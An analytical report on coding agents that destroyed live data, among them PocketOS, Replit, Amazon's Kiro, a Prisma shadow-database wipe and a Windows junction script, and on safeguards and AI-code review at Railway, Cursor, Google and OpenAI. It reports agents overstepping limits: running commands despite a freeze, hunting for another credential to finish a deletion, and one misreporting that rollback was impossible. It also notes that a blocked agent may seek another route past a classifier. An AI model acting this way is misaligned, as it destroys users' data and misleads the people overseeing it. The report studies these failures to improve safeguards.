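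Crane's alternative, approval through a channel the agent cannot use, is stronger, but some of his examples don't meet that standard. An agent with access to the user's mailbox could approve its own request by email. A code from an app on a phone is safer. Railway's command-line program can take such a code when deleting a volume, and the dashboard requires one from administrators who have set up these codes. A person in a hurry could still paste the code into the chat to let the agent continue. A company could require codes only for production volumes, which its scripts rarely need to delete, so automated clean-up of other volumes would still work.

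Soft delete is the safeguard most certain to have helped. PocketOS would still have had an outage, because its software would have lost its database, but Crane noticed the deletion within ten minutes and could have restored the volume from the dashboard, regardless of why the agent sent the command, how Cursor was set up or how much the token allowed. However, a provider can hold back a deletion only because nothing outside its own systems has changed yet, so it can't do the same for an email that an agent has already sent.

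**Independent backups** would also have worked whatever the cause, but more data would have been lost. With a copy from the night before, PocketOS would have lost less than a day of bookings instead of three months. The backups must be stored outside the volume and where the token can't access them. An account token covers all of a customer's resources on Railway, so a second copy in the same account may not be safe.

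Small companies have understandable reasons for not making such copies. After reading about PocketOS, document8n asked for advice on Railway's forum in *What are best practices for backing up the production data?* Another customer suggested sending scheduled copies to a different storage provider. document8n thought it excessive to set up and monitor one provider just to back up another, and considered keeping a copy in the same Railway project instead. A Railway employee warned that this would not be a real backup if something took down the whole project.

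Railway's later instructions don't quite follow that advice. *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, Railway's guide to the type of database that document8n used, promises an offsite copy that would survive anything happening to the project, but its first step creates the storage for that copy inside the project. The guide also mentions storage outside Railway as an alternative, which a customer worried about a case like PocketOS should choose.

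### What Railway has changed

Railway's *Changelog #0288*, dated 1 May 2026, announced the 48-hour delay for deletions through the API and named the agent incident as the reason. Abdelwahab said that Railway had also delayed the deletion of the backups. If an agent sent the same command today, the customer would have two days to reverse it.

On 15 May, Railway released point-in-time recovery for Postgres databases. The feature continuously copies a record of every change to separate storage, so a customer can restore the database to a chosen moment in roughly the past four weeks. It suits cases where an agent or a faulty update damages data without deleting the volume, because the customer can return to the minute before the damage.

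Railway had also told customers that it was separating backups from volumes, so that deleting a volume could no longer delete its backups. Its documentation doesn't yet reflect that change. According to the October version of the Postgres guide, only copies that customers make and store elsewhere survive the deletion of a volume or project. In December, the page on backups still included a warning that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. The grace period reduces the risk for deletions but not for wiping.

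Railway's safeguards may also not cover the deletion of a whole environment. In *Accidental Deletions of live Environment* (ebuka101), a customer asked Railway to restore a production environment that an engineer had deleted, and cited the company's post about undoing deletions. An employee replied that the post did not cover environments and that the data was gone. The exchange is undated, so Railway may have changed this since.

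Railway's API tokens have changed less. As of December 2026, the tokens described in its documentation still had no limits on the types of command they could run. In August, dimau asked in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents* for a read-only token so that an agent could inspect production without being able to damage it. The accepted answer was that Railway had none. It recommended telling the agent in writing to ask before any destructive action, which is the kind of safeguard that had failed at PocketOS.

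OAuth comes closer to what dimau wanted. An app can request access as a viewer, member or administrator, and its access tokens expire after an hour. Railway's separate service for agents also uses OAuth, so it leaves no token file for an agent to find. But connecting an agent to this service doesn't remove other credentials from the computer, and an agent that finds one can still call the ordinary API, as the PocketOS agent did. Abdelwahab therefore goes too far when he says that the service's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

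Railway's command-line program now also refuses to delete a file inside a volume when an agent runs the command, and requires a person to do it. Railway's documentation describes no such refusal for deleting an entire volume.

### What Cursor has changed

Cursor changed its approval settings twice in the month after Crane's post, though it has not publicly linked either change to PocketOS. On 22 May, it stopped offering Ask Every Time to new users. They can get the same result by choosing the allowlist mode and leaving the list empty. A week later, Cursor introduced Auto-review, the current default, which sends some commands to a classifier.

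Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, explain how Cursor built and tested the classifier. The classifier checks whether the user's request justifies an action, and it can read project files first, for example to find out what a script would do. Cursor tested it on 6,122 labelled actions from about 12 hours of work by its own developers. Because serious mistakes were rare in that data, the company also invented cases in which an agent read secrets or touched production data. The team ran cases repeatedly and tightened the classifier's instructions when its decision on an action varied between runs.

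In use, the classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats include at least one interruption. Gomes and McPeak compare this with the previous settings of some business customers, which blocked around 40% of actions. These figures are good evidence that Auto-review interrupts people less. They don't show how much protection it gives, because Gomes and McPeak don't report how many dangerous actions the classifier let through, either in the tests or in use.

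Auto-review would have had a fair chance of stopping the PocketOS deletion. Railway is still not on Cursor's standard list of allowed internet addresses, so the request could not have run in the sandbox and would have gone to the classifier. The user hadn't asked for a deletion, which would have been a clear reason for the classifier to block it. But if PocketOS had put curl on its allowlist, the command would have run without going through the classifier.

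When the classifier blocks an action, it sends the reasons to the agent, which can then try something else. This often saves the user an interruption, but it could also lead an agent to look for another way to do the same thing. The PocketOS agent had already searched for a different credential when the first one didn't match.

Users can also give the classifier their own rules in plain English, such as requiring approval for every Amazon cloud command. This is better than putting the rule only in the agent's prompt, because a different model from the one doing the work applies it, but it still relies on a model's judgement. According to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), a log of changes to the documentation, Cursor revised its security pages in June to describe the allowlists and the classifier as best-effort protections rather than hard security boundaries.

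The latest relevant change, available since 1 October, lets Cursor users require approval before the agent reads files outside the project folder. This might have interrupted the PocketOS agent before it found the token that let it delete the volume, if the token was stored outside that folder, which Crane doesn't specify. The restriction is off by default, so a Cursor agent can still read files elsewhere on the computer without asking unless the user turns it on.

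## Reports of other damage done by coding agents

Other people had lost data to coding agents before PocketOS did, and more have since. In each of the six cases below, the agent reportedly acted directly on files or on a running system, so no code reviewer had a chance to stop it. For three of the six, the only evidence is one person's account.

| Case | Loss | Recovery | Rests on the word of |
|---|---|---|---|
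| Replit's agent, July 2025 | Records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies | The user recovered the data | The user and Replit's chief executive |
| Amazon's Kiro, December 2025 | 13 hours of a tool that shows customers their cloud costs | The service came back | Four unnamed people; Amazon disputes the cause |
| Claude Code on Alexey Grigorev's website, reported March 2026 | Two and a half years of records, with their snapshots | Grigorev got the data back with help from Amazon's support staff | Grigorev alone |
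| Claude Opus 5 on a personal website, July 2026 | All 22 tables of the database | Most of the data was recoverable | One Reddit user |
| Claude Code on a Windows project, September 2026 | 48,218 files and the project's version history | None reported | One Reddit user, in a post since deleted |
| A Swedish television series, October 2026 | The finished edit of a season | The raw footage survived | A newspaper's unnamed sources; the broadcaster disputes the cause |

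### Agents that could reach live data

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for online software businesses, was trying out Replit, a platform whose agent builds apps from descriptions in plain language. Fortune reported that his project was under a "code and action freeze" and that the agent had instructions not to proceed without a person's approval. It ran commands anyway and deleted the records in the live database.

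The freeze seems to have been only an instruction to the model. After Lemkin complained, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised a planning mode in which the agent could not change the code. Masad also confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data, and called this unacceptable. Replit then began to separate development and production databases automatically. If they had already been separate, an agent that ignored the freeze would have damaged only test data.

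Lemkin's case is also a rare one in which part of an agent's own account of an accident could be checked. The agent wrote that it had panicked when its queries came back empty, which nobody can verify. It also wrote that a rollback would not work, but this was wrong, since Lemkin recovered the data by hand. He told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would not have relied on the agent's word.

A year later, a developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website and described the result in a Reddit post, which Antipov (2026) retells in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*. The developer was reworking the site's comparison pages and had let the agent run commands and repair the database by itself. The agent used Prisma, a tool that keeps a database's structure in line with the code, to compare two versions of that structure. Prisma can use a "shadow" database for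 this, a scratch copy that it empties and rebuilds from the project's saved change scripts. The agent gave Prisma the live database's address as the shadow, so Prisma emptied the live database. Because the change scripts were out of date, they did not recreate two of the tables, even as empty ones.

Action approval might well have failed here. The PocketOS command contained the word "volumeDelete", but this one was "prisma migrate diff", and programmers usually use "diff" for a harmless comparison. To refuse it, an approver would have needed to notice the live database's address in the command's settings and know what Prisma does to a shadow database. A read-only login would have prevented the loss. The developer's backups covered only part of the data.

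A person's mistake led automation to erase Alexey Grigorev's real system, including the network, the services and the database. Grigorev, an engineer, wanted to move a website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service, and have it share another site's infrastructure. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* notes that Claude had advised against sharing. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, traces the deletion to a setup mistake on a new laptop, after which the automation could not distinguish the real system from duplicates that were safe to remove.

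Grigorev later wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" by letting it both prepare the changes and carry them out, which removed the checks that should have prevented the deletion. He could have set Claude Code to require his approval before making changes. Because he blames himself, he had less reason than Crane to slant the story, though it is still only his account. Like Crane, he lost the snapshots along with the database and needed his provider's staff to get the data back.

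### A faulty script that ran at once

The developer who lost 48,218 files in September 2026 was using Claude Code to repair software for analysing historical data on stock options. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the agent had instructions to copy the files it needed, fix and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. The first ten of the eleven repair tasks went well, and the last was to rebuild the "mirror", the set of copies used for testing.

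Antipov (2026) explains in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* that an existing script could not refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote another to delete the old mirror first. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but lead to folders elsewhere on the disk, in this case the originals. The new script followed them and deleted the files there. In 103 seconds it removed 55,550 files, of which only 7,332 belonged to the mirror. The agent then told the developer to stop and read, because it had broken something, but the script had already finished.

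Lemkin's agent ran commands it had been told not to run. In this case, the damage apparently came from a bug in a script meant to delete only copies, not from a decision to break a rule, so a more strongly worded rule about the originals would probably not have helped. Someone who read the script before it ran could have found the bug, but the agent wrote it and immediately ran it on the developer's computer, without a pull request. The case therefore belongs with the direct actions, even though the fault was in code. Asking the developer for approval would have helped only if they had opened the script and remembered that the mirror was full of junctions.

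The script also deleted most of the folder inside the project where Git keeps its history, so the developer could no longer undo the damage with Git. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had the files' contents. The developer admitted to having no current copy in a remote repository. Claude Code has a sandbox, but Antipov notes that on Windows it works only with WSL2, which runs Linux inside Windows.

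Articles about this case appeared in three languages, but all rely on the same Reddit post, which had already disappeared when TechRadar published *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* on 25 September. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* and the Ukrainian report both take their facts from TechRadar. Antipov wrote that nobody had independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

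### Two cases in which the company blames people

In mid-December 2025, AWS customers in parts of mainland China could not use Cost Explorer, which shows them what they are spending, for 13 hours. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* linked the outage to Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes, and that the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees said that AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that the engineers had not needed the second person's approval that is normally required.

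Amazon replied that the cause was user error, a role with the wrong permissions, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorization by default, but that the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected". It also said no customer had contacted it about the interruption.

The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted a production environment. If Kiro did delete one, the permissions made the deletion possible and the agent chose it as a repair. Amazon's comparison with other tools covers only the permissions. An engineer with the same access could also have deleted the environment, but might never have considered that a sensible fix. Amazon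 also has a commercial interest in its version, since it sells such agents to AWS customers, as GeekWire observes.

Several Amazon employees told the Financial Times that there had been a second, earlier outage, and three of them linked it to Amazon Q Developer, an older coding assistant. Amazon told the newspaper that "both instances" were user error and that the second had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. In its later post, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Amazon hasn't explained what the earlier incident was, but both statements can be true if it happened in a part of Amazon outside AWS.

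The Swedish television case is the weakest of the six. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* relies on sources of the newspaper Aftonbladet, who said that an AI agent with access to the production server had deleted a finished season of the competition show *The Challenge*. Nobody has reported what the agent's task was, so it may not have been a coding agent. TV4, the broadcaster that commissioned the show, investigated and blamed "the human factor" rather than AI. As with Kiro, that could mean that a person gave the agent too much access. The programme director blamed a failed backup system. The makers still had the raw footage but had to re-edit the whole season.

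### Faulty code that reached customers

Code review is meant to prevent a different kind of accident, in which somebody merges and deploys faulty code. Amazon's retail business had at least one faulty deployment in early March 2026, when its website and shopping app failed for nearly six hours. Customers could not check out or see prices, and Amazon blamed an erroneous "software code deployment".

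Whether AI contributed to that failure is disputed. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted an internal meeting's briefing note, which described a "trend of incidents" without identifying them and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among their features. Roytburg's *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026) reports that someone removed the reference to AI before the meeting and that the Financial Times saw both versions.

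Amazon says that none of the outages discussed at the meeting involved AI-written code. It says that in one of them, which it doesn't identify, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. A change made on such advice could fairly be called AI-assisted even if a person typed every line, so the note and the denial may both be accurate. Amazon's further statement that the cause was "unrelated to AI" is harder to accept. The company seems to mean that its systems should have contained the engineer's mistake, which is a reasonable point about how far the damage spread but doesn't account for the tool's bad advice.

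On the public evidence, Amazon had a serious failure of deployed code, but nobody has shown that AI wrote the code. This distinction matters for code review because a reviewer can look for faults in the changed lines but may not know that their author relied on an out-of-date page.

A near miss offers a clearer example of faulty AI-written code. David Loker of CodeRabbit, a company that sells code review, told Nolan about code from an AI assistant that looked valid but rested on wrong assumptions about the company's own systems. It would have crashed the production database, and it might have passed a quick review. Nolan doesn't say how it was caught before release. CodeRabbit profits from worry about such code, so the anecdote deserves some caution, though the fault is plausible. A reviewer who checks only the code's internal logic would miss it.

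TechTarget also describes a 2025 case in which malicious instructions for an AI model appeared in Amazon Q's extension for the code editor VS Code. AWS traced this to a GitHub token with the wrong scope. This was an attack, not a coding agent's mistake, but it shows that an over-broad token can endanger a product's code as well as its data.

### Review rules after the incidents

After the Kiro outage, Amazon introduced "mandatory peer review for production access". This is closer to action approval than to code review, because it concerns access to the live system, and it addresses the gap that employees had described. But The Stack noted that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent. If an engineer gets approval once and an agent then works for hours with the same permissions, the peer has approved the access but not the individual commands.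 Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers should generally not be able to run commands in production, with or without AI.

Amazon says it never made the better-known rule. According to the Financial Times, Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, wrote in the March briefing note that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted changes. Other outlets repeated this as a new company policy. Amazon told Rogelberg, for *‘Proceed with caution’* (2026), that it does not require such sign-off, and its own post calls reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools "false".

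Amazon apparently tightened its controls more generally. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes temporary measures for roughly 335 systems that directly affect shoppers, such as ordering and payments. NDTV, citing Business Insider's report on internal documents, quotes Treadwell as writing that the measures would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the shop. A temporary rule for every change to those systems would be compatible with the denial, since it would apply whether or not an engineer had used AI. Alternatively, Amazon may have dropped the sign-off rule after Treadwell proposed it. Either way, it is a mistake to cite Amazon as a company that requires senior engineers to approve AI-assisted code.

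A rule limited to AI-assisted changes would also be hard to apply. Somebody has to declare that a change is AI-assisted, and an engineer who took advice from a chatbot and then typed the code might not consider it AI-assisted. A rule based on how much damage a system's failure could do avoids this problem.

Replit's response relied less on people. Its separate databases and better rollback tools don't require anyone to read a change or approve a command, so they also suit users like Lemkin who work alone.

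### What a collection of incidents can and cannot establish

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a failure can happen. If the developer described the Opus 5 case correctly, a command for comparing databases can empty one. A toolmaker can test the command and add a warning without knowing how often this happens.

The cases can't show how often agents cause damage, because nobody counts the runs in which nothing went wrong or the losses that people keep to themselves. The ten successful repair tasks before the 48,000 files disappeared became public only because the eleventh failed. Suppose agents worked on live databases a million times in a year and wiped the database in one run out of every 20,000, or 50 times in all. If one loss in ten reached the press, the public would hear of five. The public would also hear of five if agents wiped the database in one run out of every 200,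 or 5,000 times in all, and one loss in a thousand reached the press.

The cases also don't show whether agents do worse than people. Employees also delete the wrong database, but journalists are less likely to hear of it, and an agent's written apology makes a good headline. The reports on Replit, Opus 5 and the 48,000 files all used such an apology. Comparing outages by size doesn't answer the question either. The Financial Times noted that neither of the AWS incidents it reported came close to the 15-hour outage of October 2025, which took many companies' services offline and which it did not attribute to an AI tool.

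Amazon told The Register that it had not seen compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools, but it gave no data that outsiders could check (*Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*). Amazon probably has the records for a fair comparison, which would give the number of incidents per thousand changes, with and without AI, for similar work done with similar permissions. If the work differed, an agent that people trust only with easy tasks could look safer than it is.

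Public databases of AI incidents don't solve these problems, because they draw heavily on the same press reports. They also treat disputed facts differently. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* says Kiro was "reportedly" involved and records Amazon's objection. OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), whose summary is AI-generated, also mentions the objection but states as fact that Kiro made "unauthorized changes". But Amazon and the newspaper's sources both say the engineers had let the tool act or had given it permissions that allowed the change. A count of entries in the two databases would therefore include different judgements about the same outage.

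Press reports probably also overrepresent direct actions by agents relative to faulty merged code. When an agent wipes a database, the owner notices within minutes and can usually find the command. A fault in merged code may take weeks to appear and then looks like any other bug. By then several people may have edited the lines. The company may never ask whether a model wrote them, and it has little reason to publish the answer. The larger number of direct-action cases here is therefore poor evidence that code review is working.

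## Public statements by OpenAI and Google on AI-written code

Google and OpenAI have both said publicly that people remain in charge of AI-written code, but they describe this in different words, and their percentages may not measure the same thing.

### Google's 75%

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, published a blog post on 22 April 2026 for the opening of the company's Cloud Next conference. In it he wrote that about 75% of Google's new code was now "AI-generated and approved by engineers", according to Infinity Compliance's *75% of all new code at Google is AI-generated, Sundar Pichai says* (2026). The share had been 50% the previous autumn, and Kanchwala (2026), in *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*, puts it at around 30% in 2025.

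Pichai's wording has changed along with the percentage. On an earnings call in October 2024, when the share was just over a quarter, he said that engineers "reviewed and accepted" the AI-generated code. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse #113* found that phrase more interesting than the percentage and took it to mean that no such code reached production without human review. The newer word, "approved", is a little weaker because it doesn't specify what engineers did before approving the code. But the change is weak evidence that Google dropped the review step, and Capacity's (2026) report on the conference speech still describes engineers reviewing the code.

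Journalists used "review" and "approve" interchangeably. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by* reports Google as saying that human developers review the code after AI generates it. Keegan reported in Sherwood News that Pichai said engineers approve all code, but the sentence in the post covers only AI-generated code.

### Brockman's 80%

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, spoke to an audience of mostly startup founders at AI Ascent, a conference held by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. Alfred Lin, a Sequoia partner, asked him how a startup should build products when the models keep improving. Brockman told the founders to "lean in" and said that agentic coding tools had gone from "writing 20% of your code to writing 80% of your code" during December, according to the transcript of Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's Greg Brockman* (2026).

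"Your code" most naturally means the code of anyone who programs with these tools. Lin asked how OpenAI itself uses Codex only after Brockman had finished this answer. Brockman had also used the same numbers earlier in April, when he told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that December's new models went from being able to do "like 20% of your tasks to like 80%". That describes what the models could do, and he could say it without anyone having counted any code. Since he used the same round numbers for both tasks and code, he was probably giving an impression rather than a measurement.

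The remark changed as others repeated it. Sequoia Capital wrote in its description of the video that the tools wrote 20% of your code "last December" and write 80% now, so a jump within one month became a change over several months. JBizNews wrote of "developer code", which is close to what Brockman said. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026), made the remark a statement about OpenAI. The article credits Business Insider for the claim, so that change may not have started with The Next Web.

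The headline misreports the talk, but its figure may be too low for OpenAI's own code. When the podcast The Knowledge Project asked Brockman how much of that code AI now writes, he said "it's hard to know what percent is not", according to the show notes from Farnam Street, the podcast's publisher. His answer is consistent with 80%, 95% or nearly all of the code, and it suggests that he had no exact count.

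Other people at OpenAI have described the same shift without giving a percentage. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki told MIT Technology Review that "Nobody really edits code all the time anymore" and that staff manage groups of Codex agents instead. Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet that reported the interview, left "all the time" out of its headline, which makes the claim much stronger. In his February guidance to staff, as retold in gu-log's *Inside OpenAI* (2026), Brockman also dated the change to December.

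The numbers OpenAI has given since then mostly don't measure AI-written code. In June it reported that 98% of its employees use Codex agents. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents* that all the data come from OpenAI. The figure also includes people who don't program, and an employee who uses an agent to summarize email counts as much as one who uses it to write software.

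In November, OpenAI's Brian Yang described how the company had built its advertising product for ChatGPT. According to InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026), Codex agents built it with no human-written code. This was a single new product, which is an easier case than an old system full of code that people wrote years ago.

### Both statements came before the deletion

Sequoia Capital's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026) dates the event where Brockman spoke to 20 April, four days before the PocketOS agent deleted the database, which would mean he was not responding to the deletion. The Next Web dates his talk to a Thursday, which would be 30 April, but that was the day Sequoia released the video.

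A remark in the talk confirms the earlier date. Brockman says that OpenAI had "just announced today" a tool called Chronicle, which lets Codex use recent content from the user's screen. OpenAI (2026) announced Chronicle on X on 20 April, and Brockman (2026) posted about it the same day.

The podcast interview was out by 22 April, the date of the host's post that Brockman shared, and Pichai's blog post appeared the same day. Neither man could have been responding to Crane's account of the deletion, which appeared on 25 April.

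Journalists later connected the companies' statements with the PocketOS deletion. After the video came out, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman says agentic coding tools went from writing 20%* (2026), a 1 May item in the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks, reported Brockman's number alongside Pichai's. News summaries in the first days of May added the PocketOS deletion. The three can reasonably be discussed together, but this order makes Pichai's phrase "approved by engineers" look like a reassurance about such accidents, which he never offered.

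Neither leader appears to have commented on PocketOS since. Brockman came closest in a September interview with the newsletter Stratechery, before OpenAI released its Astra model. He said companies still have to work out guardrails, supervision and ways to trace what agents do, according to 卜, in *OpenAI总裁*. He also conceded that OpenAI's own sandbox had been flawed in a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

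### What a percentage of code can count

Neither Pichai's sentence nor Brockman's specifies a unit, and the choice of unit can greatly change the result. Suppose a team merges ten pull requests in a week. An agent wrote one, which updates 820 lines across the project to a new format, and people wrote the other nine, at 20 lines each. AI then wrote 82% of the lines but only 10% of the pull requests. If people used an autocomplete tool to finish a few lines in each of the nine, AI was "involved" in all ten.

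The amount of code attributed to AI also depends on when it is counted. If a developer accepts a ten-line suggestion and then rewrites eight of the lines, a tool that counts accepted suggestions records ten lines of AI code, while one that counts what reaches the main codebase records two. Counting characters instead of lines would give a different result, especially if the developer changed only a word or two in each line.

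According to The Next Web, the 80% figure could mean that AI wrote 80% of the lines that went into OpenAI's codebase, or that it played some part in 80% of the coding work. The publication thinks Brockman's remark on the podcast fits the second reading better. The remark could equally mean that AI writes so much of the code that the rest is hard to find.

Even with a clear unit, a share doesn't show whether people are writing less code. Google's rise from 50% to 75% could mean that its engineers wrote half as much as before and AI made up the difference, or that they wrote as much as before while AI's output tripled. Pichai's sentence fits both cases. In the second case, if people keep writing 100 lines while AI goes from 100 to 300, the total doubles from 200 lines to 400. The amount of code waiting for somebody's approval also doubles, which matters more for human review than the percentage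 does.

None of these measures captures quality. Once an engineer has approved a change, a line with a serious fault counts toward the 75% as much as a good one. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about language models, argues in *A model that produces code which compiles and passes the tests* that code that does both may still be incorrect, insecure or hard to maintain. A computer can check in seconds whether the tests pass, but assessing the other qualities takes judgement. Judging quality would require comparing similar changes made with and without AI, as it would for Amazon's outages.

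Pichai also cited a complex code migration that he said agents and engineers, working together, had finished six times faster than would have been possible a year earlier. Semafor called such time savings "pretty impossible to fact-check". Google and OpenAI both sell coding agents, so both benefit from reporting large numbers.

Better evidence comes from outside the two companies. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied records of 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, at 718 firms. The firms adopted AI tools at different times, so they could compare firms that had just started using the tools with those that hadn't yet. Agents raised coding productivity, but the firms' software output rose by less. Code reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of code changes needed revision.

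That is a reason not to treat a high percentage as a measure of progress. It doesn't prove that agents write worse code, since reviewers may look harder at changes they know an agent wrote, or agents' changes may be larger.

### Approving code, answering for it and reading it

Pichai said that engineers approved Google's AI-written code. Brockman, in Shopifreaks' paraphrase, said that OpenAI makes sure a human is responsible for all the code it merges. Neither claimed in these statements that someone read every line, but the coverage conflates all three claims.

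Companies can record and count approvals, but an outsider can't tell from the phrase "approved by engineers" whether the code was checked independently by a colleague or approved by the same person who gave the agent the task. The older word "accepted" is even less clear, because programmers also use it for taking an autocomplete suggestion with a keystroke. An approval also looks the same in the records whether the engineer spent an hour or ten seconds on the change.

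A person can be responsible for code they have never seen, because responsibility concerns what happens when something goes wrong. Several weeks before PocketOS lost its data, Brockman told Kantrowitz that if an agent breaks your website and your users suffer, "it's not really the agent's fault. It's your fault." He compared the user of agents to someone who hires a general contractor to build a house. The owner needn't follow every detail, but should care if the details are wrong and should step back only where the contractor has earned trust. On this view, a user can responsibly leave some code unread.

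It's a reasonable standard, but it works only if the responsible person is still around and able to fix the code. That isn't always so at OpenAI. Anyone there can now use AI to build internal apps that draw on the company's shared data systems, and when one fails, the infrastructure team often has to deal with it, even though that team neither asked for the app nor built it. "Nobody owns it anymore except us," Tang, who works on the team, told Every.

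Reading every line is unlikely to be a general practice, judging by what OpenAI's managers say about their work. Sherwin Wu, who leads engineering for the company's API, said in February that about 95% of the engineers there use Codex, often with 10 to 20 agents running at once. According to the summary of the Lenny's Podcast episode *Engineers are becoming sorcerers* (2026), OpenAI had cut the time for a code review from 10–15 minutes to 2–3. Three minutes is enough to read a small fix carefully, but reading a 500-line change in that time would mean reading almost three lines a second.

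Tibo Sottiaux, who runs Codex, has gone further and argued that people should spend less of their attention on reading code. According to 龙, in *Codex主管Tibo*, he said in September that every pull request at OpenAI has to pass an automatic AI security check, which blocks the merge if it finds a problem. He considers the company's models better than people at checking code for correctness and security. In his view, people should instead discuss what a change is for and whether it is worth making, ideally before anyone writes it. If he is right about the models, people could read less code without making it less safe, but the person meant by "a human is responsible" would then be relying on a machine's judgment.

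Google's staff complain about different things. An employee told 404 Media that AI had relieved the bottleneck in writing code but that everything else had become a bottleneck, including "human review delays". A popular joke on the company's internal message boards contrasted people cheerfully submitting enormous AI-written changes with their grim reviewers. An article on Google Cloud's website likewise says the constraint has moved to the people who review, test and integrate the code. These complaints are mild evidence that Google's reviewers do look at what they approve, since approving code without reading it would cause little delay. They are also a reason to expect pressure on reviewers to look less closely.

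Brockman's assurance, as Shopifreaks reports it, covers only merged code, not commands like the one that deleted PocketOS's volume. OpenAI was moving towards fewer human checks on agents' actions. On the evening of 23 April in the United States, less than a day before the deletion, Brockman (2026) announced auto-review, a new Codex feature that uses a second agent to judge whether a proposed action is safe, "reducing human approvals to only when they're really needed".

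## Engineering documents on how OpenAI and Google review code

Google's published rules require a second engineer to approve almost every code change before it enters the codebase. At OpenAI, people on one team look at every pull request, while another team lets agents review and merge each other's work. The percentages of AI-written code, 75% in Semafor's report on Google and 80% in The Next Web's on OpenAI, don't measure how much of that code people review.

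### OpenAI's general guidance

In February 2026, Brockman gave OpenAI's staff guidance on code written with agents. He said that a person has to be accountable for all the code that staff merge, that reviewers should hold it to the same standard as human-written code, and that authors should understand what they submit. The last is the most demanding, because understanding 500 lines that an agent wrote takes about as long as reviewing them properly, while an employee can accept responsibility for them in a second.

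Some employees don't meet that standard. Emma Tang, who heads OpenAI's data infrastructure team, told Every that colleagues who "don't even know Flink", a system for analysing continuous streams of data, submit programs built with it. When such code breaks, they often can't help fix it. Her team now receives five to ten times as many pull requests as a year earlier, and internal reliability problems, such as late data and dashboards that fail to load, have also increased.

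This is one team's experience, and that team probably sees more failures than most because so much of the company's software depends on its systems. Tang also gives no failure rate, and five times as many changes would cause five times as many failures even if each change were as reliable as before. The Google employees' complaints about slow reviews, which 404 Media reported, show that some people find the volume hard to handle, but not how many do or whether more faults get through.

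A small team that runs an internal data analysis tool follows Brockman's guidance more closely. More than 5,000 employees use the tool, and many now submit changes written by Codex. Codex first helps the author test and document the change, and then a separate Codex bot reviews it. People look at every pull request but concentrate on those that are large, risky or important for reliability. For these, they ask more agents to investigate specific concerns, such as whether rewriting one part could disrupt another system. The largest changes may go through the process again with more than a dozen agents. Every doesn't report how long the human reviewers spend on a change.

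### A product with no hand-written code

Another OpenAI team stopped requiring human review. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an internal product that three engineers began in late August 2025 under the rule that nobody could write its code by hand. Five months later, it had about a million lines of code and 1,500 merged pull requests. Hundreds of employees had used it, and some people outside the company were testing it.

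Those totals work out at roughly 670 lines per pull request. Each engineer was responsible for about 3.5 pull requests a day, so reading everything would have meant reading more than 2,000 lines a day. The team decided that people could review pull requests but didn't have to. A typical change went through these steps:

1. An engineer describes the task. Codex writes the change and starts its own copy of the app to check that it works.
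2. Codex reviews its own change and asks other agents to review it.
3. Codex responds to their comments, and to any from people, and revises the code until all the reviewing agents are satisfied.
4. Automated tests run. Codex repairs what fails, and often simply reruns tests that fail at random.
5. Codex often merges the pull request itself. It is supposed to involve a person only when the decision needs human judgment.

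At first, the third step didn't always finish. In Latent Space's April interview, *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, Lopopolo said the agent writing the code accepted the reviewing agent's comments too readily, so the two could keep going without agreeing on a version. The team told the reviewers to lean towards merging and not to raise minor problems, and let the writing agent postpone or reject comments. Reviews then finished, but the agents' approval meant less than before. Human authors also reject comments, but a human reviewer who disagrees can refuse to approve the change.

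Lopopolo says in the interview that most human review now happens after the merge, so the phrase "0% human review" in its subtitle is an overstatement. He compares his position to leading a 500-person organization, where he would read a sample of the code to find out what the teams were struggling with. He also describes Symphony, a newer system for managing the agents, which can send a pull request to a person before the merge. If that person rejects it, Symphony discards the work and an agent starts again from scratch.

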